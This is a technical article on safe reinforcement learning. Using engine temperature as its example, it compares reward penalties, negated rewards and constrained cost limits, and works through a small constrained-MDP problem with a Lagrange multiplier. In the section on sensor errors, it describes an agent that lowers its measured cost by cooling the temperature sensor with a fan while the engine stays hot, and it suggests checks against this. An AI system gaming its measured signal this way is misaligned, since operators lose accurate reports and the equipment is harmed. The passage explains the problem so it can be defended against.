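# Writing safety as a cost instead of a reward in reinforcement learning: the example of engine temperature

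## Rewards, costs and constraints in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes the system it controls, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Over many trials it adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Engineers have used the method to play games, control robots and cool data centres. With physical machines, the agent can damage the equipment while still earning high rewards, a problem that games mostly lack. An engine that delivers plenty of power may also be overheating, so the controller's designer has to decide how the agent will find out about the heat.

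People use "treating safety as a cost" to describe three different methods. An engineer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the engine is too hot, restate the whole task as a cost to minimize, or track heat separately from the reward and set a limit on it. Only some of these methods change what the agent does.

### The vocabulary, for an engine

An engine controller might pick a throttle setting once a second. The *state* is the information the agent has at that moment, such as the engine's temperature, speed and load. *Markov Decision Problems*, a set of lecture notes by Bagnell and Boots, defines a state as a summary so complete that earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of the future. An engine at 95 °C and heating up has a different future from one at 95 °C and cooling, so temperature alone would not be enough, and the designer would have to add its rate of change or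 something similar. The *action* is the throttle setting. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may be random, with a probability for each setting. When the next state depends only on the present state and action, the problem is a *Markov decision process*.

An *episode* is one run of a task from start to end, such as ten minutes on a test bench. Some tasks have no natural end, such as running a generator day and night.

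The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later ones counting less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, does the shrinking:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99 and one step per second, a reward one minute ahead counts for about 55% of its undiscounted value, and a reward five minutes ahead for about 5%. Bagnell and Boots also interpret γ as the probability that the process continues at each step, with no further reward once it has stopped. Discounting keeps the total reward finite in a task that never ends, but Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) object in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* that the discount factor is arbitrary and has little meaning in engineering terms.

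The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the agent's expected return when it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. Two engine states can earn the same reward now but differ in value, because the hotter engine will soon have to throttle back. The highest achievable value in each state is $V^*(s)$.

### Maximising a reward or minimising a cost

Richard Bellman worked out in the 1950s how to find the best policy without comparing whole futures one by one. His method, dynamic programming, rests on an equation that ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

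$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next. The bracket holds the reward now plus the expected discounted value of the engine's state one second later. Researchers call this sum the action value, or Q-value, and the best policy picks the throttle setting that makes it largest.

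Now write the same task as a cost, $\ell(s,a) = -r(s,a)$, and let $J^*(s)$ be the lowest expected total cost from state s:

$$J^*(s) = \min_a \Big[\, \ell(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, J^*(s') \Big]$$

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the value of a state under an optimal policy as the minimum, over the possible controls, of the expected immediate cost plus the discounted value of the successor state.

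Multiplying the first equation by −1 shows that both equations give the same policy. The negative of the largest number in a list is the smallest of the negated numbers, so the max becomes a min and every term inside the bracket changes sign. Replacing −r with ℓ and −V\* with J\* then gives the second equation. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, each equation has exactly one solution, so $J^* = -V^*$ in every state. The chosen action is also the same. If opening the throttle has an action value of 12 and closing it has 9, the costs are −12 and −9, so opening has both the higher value and the lower cost.

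Negating the reward and replacing the max with a min have to be done together. If a programmer negates the reward but keeps the max, the agent will search for the worst policy.

The two conventions come from two fields. In control theory, as Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, describe it, the aim is most often to bring a system to a target where the cost is zero, so costs are usually positive and the controller minimises them. A standard choice is a quadratic cost,

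$$s^\top Q s + a^\top R a,$$

in which s measures the distance from the target, a is the control effort, and the designer picks the matrices Q and R to trade one against the other. For an engine this could be the squared distance from a target temperature plus the squared change in throttle. There is a technical dividend as well. In the simplest case, with linear dynamics, no noise and no discounting, the remaining cost under the best policy falls at each step by exactly the cost just paid. The same function therefore also proves that the system settles at its target.

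Reinforcement learning took its convention of maximising reward from biology. Vernade and colleagues trace one of its founding algorithms to ideas about how dopamine signals strengthen connections in the brain. Georgiev and colleagues contrast its biologically inspired rewards, which designers often tune until the behaviour looks right, with the time or energy that planning engineers count as cost. The notation also differs between fields. Powell, in *Notational conflicts in the RL literature*, traces the s, a and r of reinforcement learning to Bellman's discrete decision processes, while Dimitri Bertsekas, whose books many people in the field now read, keeps the notation of optimal control. Bertsekas's survey *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a small dictionary of equivalent terms, in which the reward of a stage is the opposite of its cost and maximising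 the value function is minimising the cost function. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) also matches the two sets of equations by a change of sign. The choice matters little as long as the equation is solved exactly, and Bagnell and Boots say they chose costs because they are "pessimistic academics".

The symbol V can mislead readers because it may stand for a quantity to maximize in one paper and minimize in another. The process-engineering tutorial, for example, uses V for the *minimum* expected cost.

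### Adding a constant to every reward

A reward can also look like a cost even though higher values are still better. If the engine's reward runs from 0 (no torque) to 1 (full torque), subtracting 1 from every reward makes it run from −1 to 0, so the agent is penalized for anything less than full torque. In a task that never ends, this doesn't change the best policy.

The reason is a geometric series. As *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* (2020) notes, a reward that always equals some number c has a return of c/(1−γ). Adding a constant b to every reward therefore gives

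$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (r_t + b) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t + \frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

The extra term, b/(1−γ), depends on neither the state nor the policy. With γ = 0.99 and b = −1 it is −100, so a policy worth 80 falls to −20, a policy worth 60 falls to −40, and the first is still better by 20. The Bellman equation gives the same result. Adding b to every reward and b/(1−γ) to every V\* adds b + γb/(1−γ) = b/(1−γ) to the bracket for each throttle setting, so the best setting doesn't change.

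Subtracting a constant from the reward leaves the best policy unchanged if two conditions hold. First, the constant must be the same in every state and for every action. A deduction that applies only when the engine is hot can change the policy, as it is meant to. Second, the task must go on forever. If an episode can end early, a policy that ends it sooner has the constant subtracted fewer times, so the best policy may change.

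### Three meanings of "safety as a cost"

Let c(s,a) equal 1 for every second in which the engine is too hot and 0 otherwise. The engineer can put this information in three places.

The most common is a *penalty inside the reward*. The agent maximises the return of

$$r(s,a) - w\,c(s,a),$$

where w is a fixed penalty weight. The weight works as a price. If full torque earns 1 per second, then w = 5 makes one second of overheating as bad as the loss of five seconds of full torque. An agent that can gain more than that by running hot will run hot, and it will be right to, given what the engineer wrote down.

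With a *negated reward*, the agent minimises the total of −r. This is the sign change from the Bellman equations, so it doesn't make the agent more cautious, although "cost-minimising controller" may sound more careful than "reward-maximising controller". If the engineer left overheating out of the reward, it is missing from the negated reward too. If the reward already included the penalty, the agent now minimises −r + w·c and arrives at the same policy as before.

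Adding a *separate cost signal with a limit* changes the problem. The agent still maximises the return of the reward r, but only among policies that keep the total of the cost c under the limit, so extra torque cannot make up for exceeding it.

With a separate limit, overheating doesn't count against a policy until it exceeds the limit, so a policy that uses the whole allowance to gain slightly more torque ranks above one that never overheats. Under a penalty, every second of overheating lowers the reward. An engineer who wants as little overheating as possible would therefore need a lower limit, or a penalty as well. The main advantage of the limit is that the engineer can justify its value more easily. Someone who knows the engine can probably say how much time above a given temperature it will tolerate, but it is harder to justify a figure for how much torque should offset a given amount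 of overheating.

The term "cost" can be confusing because this literature uses it in two ways. In control theory it is the whole objective, while in constrained reinforcement learning it is a separate signal, c, that the agent has to keep within bounds but need not minimise.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal version of the separate limit is the constrained Markov decision process, which researchers usually credit to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. For a task without a fixed end it reads

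$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

- $\pi$ is the policy, the only thing the agent can vary.
- $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step t: the engine's condition and the throttle setting.
- $r$ is the reward, which measures how well the engine does its job.
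- $c$ is the cost signal, which records harm or danger.
- $\gamma$ and $\gamma_c$ are the discount factors for reward and cost.
- $d$ is the limit.
- $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything chance can affect when the agent follows π, including the state in which the engine starts.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same discount factor for the reward and cost sums, while *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a separate one for the cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) also uses two factors, but with fixed-length episodes, and requires c to be between 0 and 1.

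The second discount factor, $\gamma_c$, can determine whether a controller that eventually overheats the engine for ever meets the cost limit. With $\gamma_c$ = 0.99, an engine that is always too hot has a total discounted cost of 1/(1−0.99) = 100, so a limit of d = 5 seems to allow overheating 5% of the time. But a controller that keeps the engine cool for the first 300 seconds and then lets it overheat for ever has a total of about 4.9, which is within the limit. An engine that warms up slowly could produce this pattern even if the agent hasn't learned to exploit the discounting. With $\gamma_c$ = 0.999, the same 5% corresponds to a limit of 50, and the same controller exceeds it with a total of about 740.

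The limit also applies to an average. A policy may satisfy it with many cool runs and a few terrible ones. Wachi and colleagues set out seven common forms of constraint, several of them stricter, and an engine shows how far apart they can be:

| What the designer limits | What it means for the engine |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | On average over many runs, the discounted overheating stays within d |
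| Probability of ever entering an unsafe state | At most, say, 1 run in 100 overheats at all |
| Expected cost at each step | At every second, the average cost stays within that second's limit |
| Total cost, with probability 1 | Every run stays within its allowance |
| Cost at each step, with probability 1 | The engine never exceeds the limit at any second |

Wachi and colleagues point out that the probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A designer who holds the expected number of hot seconds per run to 0.01 therefore also holds the chance of any overheating in a run to at most 1 in 100. This limit is cautious, because a single run with many hot seconds uses up the allowance for many good runs.

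A limit on the expected total cost is still among the most popular forms of constraint, which Wachi and colleagues attribute to its close fit with the ordinary value function. When the reward r and the cost c have the same discount factor, the return of r − λc is the return of r minus λ times the return of c. An algorithm can then treat the constrained problem as a series of ordinary penalty problems, adjusting the weight λ, called a multiplier, as it learns.

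## Turning an engine temperature into a cost signal

So far the cost signal has recorded only whether the engine is too hot. A temperature sensor gives more detail, and the designer has to choose how to convert its reading into a cost. Two reasonable choices can rank the same two engine runs in opposite orders, so the agent may learn to run the engine differently depending on which one the designer picks.

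### Why temperature suits a cost

Engineers usually know the temperature limit before anyone writes a reward. For example, the insulation on an electric motor's windings (the coils of wire that carry the current) has a rated temperature. In an example from Bishop, a specialist at the Electrical Apparatus Service Association, the temperature of the surroundings and the motor's rise above it can total 145 °C. The motor may therefore run 105 °C above its surroundings when they are at 40 °C, but only 95 °C above them when they are at 50 °C.

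Staying far below the temperature limit brings little or no extra benefit. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) show this in *Online Learning for Intelligent Thermal Management* for a mobile-phone base station without active cooling. The station's chip gets hotter as it carries more data, and in their illustration the limit is 120 °C. A policy that always carries as much traffic as possible soon overheats the chip. A cautious policy keeps it near 50 °C but carries little data, and the margin of about 70 degrees doesn't benefit phone users. Rewarding low temperature for its own sake would push the agent towards this cautious policy.

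Heat damage also adds up. When a winding passes its limit temperature, its insulation wears excessively and irreversibly, according to *Motor Temperature Observer for Four-Mass Thermal Model Based Rolling Mills*. Cooling the motor afterwards slows further wear but doesn't restore the lost life. A cost signal that is never negative works the same way, since running cool later can't reduce the total cost already accumulated from running hot.

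The claim about margin needs qualifying because insulation ages at every temperature, though more slowly when it is cool. Bishop says of winding temperature "the lower, the better". Only some cost functions include this slow ageing.

### Five cost functions and two engine runs

Let T be the engine's temperature in °C at one step, and let the limit be 110 °C. The designer could use any of these as the cost for that step:

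- **Raw temperature:** T itself.
- **Indicator:** 1 if T is above 110, otherwise 0.
- **Excess degrees:** max(0, T − 110).
- **Squared excess:** max(0, T − 110)².
- **Estimated ageing:** $2^{(T-110)/10}$, which is 1 at the limit and doubles with every further 10 °C.

Two example runs last ten steps each. In trace A, the engine stays at 111 °C throughout. In trace B, it spends one step at 140 °C and nine at 100 °C.

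| Cost function | Total for A | Total for B | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw temperature | 1110 | 1040 | B |
| Indicator | 10 | 1 | B |
| Excess degrees | 10 | 30 | A |
| Squared excess | 10 | 900 | A |
| Estimated ageing | about 10.7 | 12.5 | A |

With raw temperature as the cost, B has a lower total than A because its nine cool steps save 99 degrees, while its hot step adds only 29. Cool periods therefore offset hot ones, which is not how damage accumulates. Raw temperature also makes the agent give up torque to cool an engine from 60 °C to 50 °C, even though 60 °C is already cool enough.

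The indicator assigns the same cost to 111 °C and 140 °C, so an agent that has already crossed the limit has no incentive to stay close to it. But the indicator is easy to apply, and *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses it for six tasks, from a four-legged robot with a speed limit to a self-driving car. It fits an engine best when crossing the limit does the harm at once, for example by tripping a safety cut-out.

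Counting excess degrees reverses the ranking, because one step at 30 degrees over the limit now adds as much cost as 30 steps at one degree over. Squaring the excess gives B ninety times the cost of A and makes the total very sensitive to short spikes. A single faulty reading of 210 °C would add 10,000, more than ten times the whole cost of trace B.

The totals are nearly equal under the ageing estimate. The hot step in B adds 8, because the cost doubles three times between the limit and 140 °C. The nine steps at 100 °C add 0.5 each, so more than a third of B's total comes from time the engine spent below the limit.

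The engine is the same in every row of the table, so the cost function alone determines which trace counts as safer. Adding a separate limit can't correct a poorly chosen cost function. An engineer who allows at most 5 on the indicator accepts B and rejects A, while one who allows at most 20 excess degrees accepts A and rejects B.

### How far the ten-degree rule holds

The ageing cost rests on a rule of thumb for electrical insulation: each rise of 10 °C halves its life. The motor manufacturer Toshiba calls the rule well accepted, and adds that each 10 °C of cooling doubles the life. *Thermal management analyses of induction motor* applies the halving to the entire motor and attributes it to the Arrhenius equation, which gives the speed k of a chemical reaction:

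$$k = A\,e^{-E_a/(R\,T_{\text{abs}})}$$

Here $T_{\text{abs}}$ is the absolute temperature, $E_a$ is the reaction's energy barrier, R is the gas constant, and A reflects how often molecules collide. Insulation ages through chemical reactions, so it ages faster when hot. The temperature rise that doubles the aging rate depends on the material's energy barrier and the starting temperature, so it isn't always 10 °C.

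Published figures for how quickly heat ages transformer insulation vary. *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* uses the formula from an international transformer standard, in which the ageing rate doubles every 6 °C from a reference of 98 °C. *Fuzzy logic applied to the diagnosis of technical conditions of distribution transformers* lists ageing factors, relative to 110 °C, of 2.71 at 120 °C and 17.2 at 140 °C, where doubling every 10 °C would give 2 and 8. In the same list, the ageing rate rises by a factor of 1.98 between 190 °C and 200 °C, so the ten-degree rule fits this insulation well near 200 °C but poorly near 110 °C.

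These differences matter for the two traces. With other doubling intervals, still measured from the 110 °C limit, the totals become:

| Ageing doubles every | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| 13 °C | 10.5 | 10.2 |
| 10 °C | 10.7 | 12.5 |
| 8 °C | 10.9 | 17.2 |
| 6 °C | 11.2 | 34.8 |

With a halving interval of 6 °C, B ages the insulation three times as much as A, but with an interval of 13 °C, B ages it slightly less. A designer who wants to use an ageing cost therefore needs the halving interval for the actual material. IEC (2013), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, describes how to derive it from tests. The commission's newer standard on ageing tests, IEC (2025), assumes an Arrhenius-type relation and excludes materials that go through a first-order thermal transition, such as melting, within the range studied.

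Laboratories also have to test well above working temperatures to get results in a reasonable time. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Indicator Selection for Life Prediction of Polyimide Enameled Wire for Aviation Generators*, aged wire rated for 220 °C at 310, 330 and 350 °C. More than half of the samples at 350 °C had failed after nine four-hour cycles. Extrapolating a lifetime from 350 °C down to 220 °C means multiplying it by about 8,200 under the ten-degree rule, or by about 78,000 under an eight-degree rule.

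The rule also covers only damage from heat. *Assessing Maintenance of Medium Voltage Cable Networks Under Time-Varying Loading* (2026) restricts it mainly to cases where heat is the dominant cause of ageing, and lists moisture, mechanical stress and faulty installation as factors that can limit its use. Machine Design, a trade magazine, cautions that keeping a motor cool enough won't make it last forever. The rule describes insulation, so it suits an electric motor or a generator. The designer of a combustion-engine controller would need a damage curve for the engine's metal, seals and oil.

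### What the limit can apply to

Once the designer has a cost function, the limit can apply to its expected total, to the probability of any violation, or to every step. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a limit on the expected total with a small chemical process. The state is one cell in a grid of temperatures and concentrations, and the agent can change the coolant flow or the feed. High coolant flow might lower the temperature by one cell with probability 90% and leave it unchanged otherwise. The agent has to reach a target cell, and each step that ends above a maximum temperature adds a large cost. The expected total cost must stay below a threshold.

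Such a limit holds only on average, so Bloor and colleagues call the result statistical safety. They contrast it with hard safety, in which the process meets the constraint at every step, and say that process plants typically need hard safety.

Suppose a policy follows trace B in one run out of 20 and holds 100 °C in the other 19. Its expected total is 1.5 excess degrees per run, which satisfies a limit of 2 on the expected total. But it overheats in 5% of runs, which breaks a limit of 1% on the probability of any violation. Another policy that reaches 111 °C for one step in every run has a lower expected total, 1, but its probability of a violation is 100%. Both policies fail if the engine must never exceed 110 °C.

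A limit on the *expected total* cost suits gradual wear. Zhang and colleagues recommend it for quantities such as total energy use, and recommend per-step limits for avoiding accidents and damage. Overheating can belong to either group because it can slowly age the insulation or suddenly seize the engine. If the designer uses the indicator as the cost, a limit on the expected total restricts how often the engine is hot, on average.

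A limit on the *probability of any violation* suits an engine that one overheating would ruin. If the engine survives, further overheating in the same run doesn't raise this probability, because the run already counts as a failure. The designer also has to check whether the probability refers to a step or a run. A ten-minute run with ten steps per second has 6,000 steps, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of overheating at each step could mean that up to 6% of runs overheat. Wachi and colleagues note that problems with a limit on the probability over a whole run are hard to solve directly, and that most researchers use approximations or extra assumptions.

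When the limit applies to *every step*, the agent must never exceed it. Yu and colleagues set this kind of limit for the base station, whose chip must stay below its threshold in every time slot. Wachi and colleagues observe that constraints which must hold with certainty usually achieve more safety but less reward. These constraints can also be impossible to meet from some states. An engine at 112 °C can't return to 110 °C within a tenth of a second, whatever the agent does, so the agent has to act before the engine passes 110 °C.

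Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on total cost, if every run has to respect it, is equivalent to limiting each step's cost to whatever remains of the total. Suppose the engine is allowed 30 excess degrees in total, without discounting. After ten steps of trace A, it has 20 left. In trace B, the hot step uses all 30, so the engine may not exceed 110 °C for the rest of the run.

The designer must also decide whether the limit applies during training. An agent that experiments on a real engine can ruin it long before it learns a good policy. According to Wachi and colleagues, algorithms for total limits usually aim for safety only after training, while those for per-step limits typically try to guarantee it during training too. Yu and colleagues added a mechanism that blocks risky actions during learning, so that the agent can explore without overheating the chip. In simulation, their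 method delivered up to 88.6% of the best possible throughput, a benchmark that requires knowing in advance how well the station will shed heat.

### Thermal lag and discounting

An engine heats up slowly because it stores heat. In Yu and colleagues' model of the chip, the temperature changes at each step by the difference between the heat generated and the heat lost:

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + \frac{\Delta t}{C}\,\big(P^{\text{in}}_t - P^{\text{out}}_t\big)$$

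Here Δt is the length of a step and C is the heat capacity. Opening the throttle raises $P^{\text{in}}$ at once, but if C is large, the temperature takes many steps to follow. A time constant is the time a temperature takes to cover about 63% of the way to its new steady value. *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* gives time constants for an 1,100 kVA transformer of 9.75 minutes for the winding and 266.8 minutes for the oil around it.

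Discounting can make such slow effects disappear. Suppose full throttle takes an engine past its limit after ten minutes, and the agent acts every 0.1 seconds. The overheating begins 6,000 steps later, so with γ = 0.99 its cost shrinks by a factor of

$$0.99^{6000} \approx e^{-60} \approx 10^{-26}.$$

The agent counts the extra torque in full but discounts the later overheating to almost nothing, so even a penalty weight of a million wouldn't change its decision. The discount factor γ applies per step, so shortening the steps from 1 second to 0.1 seconds without adjusting γ cuts the agent's time horizon to a tenth.

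Whether this does any harm depends on how quickly the agent can undo its mistake. If closing the throttle at 109 °C stops the rise at once, the agent doesn't need to look ten minutes ahead. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a racing car. If the driver can avoid an obstacle by reacting 20 steps ahead, planning further ahead doesn't change the best response. In an electrical transformer, however, hot oil keeps warming the winding long after the load has dropped, so the agent must foresee overheating while it can still prevent it, which may be many minutes earlier.

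Zhang and colleagues also give a formula for how far ahead a cap on cost protects. They cap the expected discounted cost from each visited state onwards. With the indicator as the cost, if the chance of overheating at any one of the next T steps is above ε, the discounted cost is above $\varepsilon\gamma^T$. A cap of $\varepsilon\gamma^T$ therefore keeps the chance at each of those steps to at most ε. With ε = 10% and γ = 0.99, a cap of about 0.01 covers 23 seconds of engine time. To cover ten minutes, the cap would have to be below $10^{-26}$, which is far smaller than the errors in any learned estimate of the cost.

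The designer can instead use a discount factor for the cost that is closer to 1. With $\gamma_c = 0.9999$, a cost ten minutes away keeps 55% of its weight, but the agent then has to estimate totals over tens of thousands of steps, which takes more data. The designer can also let the agent choose a torque target every ten seconds and leave the fast adjustments to an ordinary controller. Ten minutes is then only 60 steps, so γ = 0.99 also leaves 55%. There is a case for not discounting ageing at all, because an hour at 120 °C uses up the same amount of insulation life next month as it does today. The transformer formula adds up the ageing without a discount factor. An agent can do the same if its episodes have a fixed length.

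### Errors in the temperature reading

The agent learns from the sensor's reading, which may differ from the temperature of the part at risk. According to Toshiba, a motor's surface is usually 20 to 30 °C cooler than its windings. If a sensor on the surface reads 110 °C, the windings may be at 130 to 140 °C, where the ten-degree rule implies that they age four to eight times as fast as at 110 °C. An engineer can lower the limit by 30 °C to allow for the gap, but the gap widens during a short burst of high current because the windings heat up before the casing does.

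A sensor can also be in the wrong place. *Motor Temperature Observer for Four-Mass Thermal Model Based Rolling Mills* describes a steel mill in which separate motors drive the upper and lower rolls. In most passes their loads differ by a factor of three or more, which overheats one motor. A cost based on the average of the two temperatures could stay at zero while that motor wears out. The same problem arises within a single winding, where the hottest spot sets the limit. Measuring the rise above the surrounding air instead of the total temperature causes a different error. In Bishop's example, a motor with its usual 105 °C rise ends up 10 °C too hot on a 50 °C day.

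When the sensor is noisy or indirect, its reading doesn't fully determine the state, so the problem is no longer an ordinary Markov decision process. Bloor and colleagues describe the standard remedy, in which the agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible true states and updates it from past readings and actions. The agent can then assign a higher probability of being over the limit to an engine that reads 108 °C after five minutes at full power than to one that reads the same after five minutes at idle.

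The agent may also find a way to lower the reading without cooling the engine. For example, if it controls a fan that blows on the sensor, running the fan brings the reading down in seconds while the metal a few centimetres away stays hot. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training strengthens whichever actions reduce the recorded cost for the least loss of torque, and cooling the sensor sacrifices far less torque than cooling the engine. Lowering the temperature limit would only strengthen the incentive to do this. A second sensor out of the fan's reach would help, and so would checking the reading against the heat balance. If the engine has been running at full power and the reading drops faster than the cooling system could remove the heat, the reading is wrong.

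## A small engine problem solved with a penalty and with a limit

With a perfect sensor and only two temperatures, cool and hot, the engine problem is simple enough to solve by hand. At each step the agent picks one of two actions. *Ease* does 1 unit of work and leaves the engine cool at the next step. *Push* does 3 units, makes a cool engine hot with probability 0.5, and keeps a hot engine hot. The cost signal is the indicator, which is 1 at each step when the engine is hot and 0 otherwise.

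The engine runs day and night, so two long-run averages describe each policy: the work per step and the share of steps in which the engine is hot. Long-run averages also remove the need for a discount factor. Three policies matter:

| Policy | Work per step | Hot time |
|---|---|---|
| Always ease | 1 | 0% |
| Push when cool, ease when hot | 7/3 | 33% |
| Always push | 3 | 100% |

Under the middle policy, a cool engine has an even chance of turning hot at each step, so it stays cool for two steps on average. It is then hot for one step before cooling again. This average cycle of three steps produces 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 units of work, and the engine is hot for one of the three steps. A fourth policy, easing when cool and pushing when hot, never heats an engine that starts cool, so it gives the same result as always easing.

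### What each penalty weight selects

With a penalty weight w, a policy's score is its work minus w times its share of hot time.

| Policy | Score | w = 0.5 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ease | 1 | **1** | 1 | **1** |
| Push when cool, ease when hot | 7/3 − w/3 | 2.17 | **1.33** | 0.67 |
| Always push | 3 − w | **2.5** | 0 | −2 |

In the first column of numbers, the best policy is always pushing, at 2.5. The best policy changes at w = 1 and again at w = 4.

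The threshold is 4 because pushing a cool engine adds 2 units of work and causes half a hot step on average, which is 4 units of work per hot step. Such pushes are worthwhile as long as the penalty per hot step is below 4. Pushing an engine that is already hot gains less work per hot step. Compared with the middle policy, always pushing adds 2/3 of a unit of work and 2/3 of a hot step, or 1 unit per hot step.

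No weight therefore reliably gives the right policy for an engineer who can accept a hot engine 10% of the time. A weight of 3.99 gives 33% hot time, and a weight of 4.01 gives none. At exactly 4, always easing and the middle policy both score 1, and so does every policy that sometimes pushes a cool engine and always eases a hot one. One of these policies keeps the engine hot 10% of the time, but the penalty gives the agent no reason to pick it over the others.

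### What a 10% limit selects

Now let the agent maximise work, with hot time of at most 10%. Of the three policies, only always easing qualifies, and it leaves the whole allowance unused. The agent can do better by randomising. If it pushes a cool engine with probability p and always eases a hot one, the share of hot time is

$$h = \frac{p}{2+p},$$

which equals 10% when p = 2/9. Out of nine cool steps, the agent then pushes in two on average, and one of those pushes heats the engine. That makes ten steps, one of them hot, with 7 units of work from easing while cool, 6 from pushing and 1 from easing while hot. The average is 1.4 units per step, 40% more than always easing.

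A computer can find this policy directly by solving a linear programme, as Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a blog post, explains for constrained problems in general. The unknowns are the shares of time that the engine spends in each combination of state and action. For this engine they are $x_{CE}$ and $x_{CP}$ for easing and pushing when cool, and $x_{HE}$ and $x_{HP}$ when hot:

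$$\max\; x_{CE} + 3x_{CP} + x_{HE} + 3x_{HP}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{CE}+x_{CP}+x_{HE}+x_{HP}=1,\quad \tfrac12 x_{CP} = x_{HE},\quad x_{HE}+x_{HP}\le 0.1,$$

with no share below zero. The middle condition says that the engine turns hot as often as it cools down again. The solution is 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so the agent pushes in 0.2 out of 0.9 cool steps, which is again 2/9.

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that never randomises. Adding a limit can remove that guarantee, and Szepesvári gives a two-state example where every deterministic policy does worse than the best random one. He also concedes that randomness can be hard to justify in engineering, because it makes decisions harder to reproduce, explain and account for. The operator of a real engine could avoid it by switching policies on a fixed schedule. Running the middle policy 30% of the time, in long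 blocks, and easing for the rest gives the same 1.4 units and 10% hot time. The agent's choice then depends on the time as well as on the temperature.

### The multiplier as a price

How can anyone be sure that 1.4 is the best possible? Take any number λ of zero or more and compute

$$g(\lambda) = \max_{\pi}\big[\text{work}(\pi) - \lambda\,(\text{hot}(\pi) - 0.1)\big].$$

For a policy within the limit, the term in round brackets is zero or negative, so the square bracket is at least as large as the policy's work. No permitted policy can therefore do more work than g(λ), whatever λ is. Each λ gives a ceiling:

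| λ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(λ) | 3 | 2.1 | 1.87 | 1.63 | **1.4** | 1.5 |

The lowest ceiling is 1.4, at λ = 4. The policy that pushes with probability 2/9 reaches this ceiling, so no permitted policy does better. Mathematicians call the search for the lowest ceiling the dual problem. Strong duality holds when the lowest ceiling equals the best permitted value, as it does here. The best λ, called the multiplier, is also the rate at which the best permitted value rises as the limit loosens, so allowing 11% hot time instead of 10% would add 0.04 units of work per step.

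Computing the multiplier once and then using it as an ordinary penalty weight does not reliably work, and Szepesvári calls the argument for it "seriously flawed". In the engine example with w = 4, a standard algorithm may return either always easing or the middle policy, since both have the top score. Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, every strategy earns Alice the same on average, but Bob can exploit any strategy of hers except playing each move a third of the time. Similarly, the engine's agent needs the one policy, among all those tied at λ = 4, that would leave λ unchanged.

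### Running the multiplier update

In practice nobody knows the multiplier in advance. The usual rule for adjusting it during training is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(h - 0.1)\big),$$

where h is the share of hot time under the current policy and η is a step size. The price of heat rises while the engine is hot too often and falls while there is slack.

Suppose that in each round the agent finds the best policy for the current λ, runs it long enough to measure h, and then updates λ with η = 1. Starting from λ = 0.05, it always pushes for two rounds and uses the middle policy for the next nine, while λ climbs to 3.95. From there it repeats these ten rounds for ever:

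| λ | 3.95 | 4.18 | 4.08 | 3.98 | 4.22 | 4.12 | 4.02 | 3.92 | 4.15 | 4.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot time | 33% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The engine is hot 33% of the time in three rounds out of ten and never hot in the rest, so hot time averages 10% and work averages 1.4. But no single round has 10% hot time, so if the engineer stops training and installs the latest policy, the engine will either be hot more than three times as often as the limit allows or never be hot and do 29% less work than it could. A smaller η brings λ closer to 4, but the policy still jumps whenever λ crosses 4.

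The engineer could keep all ten policies and draw one at random for each engine in a fleet. The fleet would then meet the limit on average, but three engines in ten would be hot a third of the time. With the 2/9 policy, every engine would be hot 10% of the time in the long run.

Whether changing the policy gradually stops the swinging depends on how fast the policy moves relative to the multiplier. Szepesvári argues that the multiplier should move fast and the policy slowly. He says that nearly all the papers on learning with constraints that use two speeds do the reverse, which kept the policy swinging between its extremes in his small simulation. The engine run above is an extreme case of a fast policy and a slow multiplier, since the agent solves for a whole new policy before each change in λ. Szepesvári's own version settled, but slowly and with oscillations that he found worrying, and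 he knew of no complete analysis of it.

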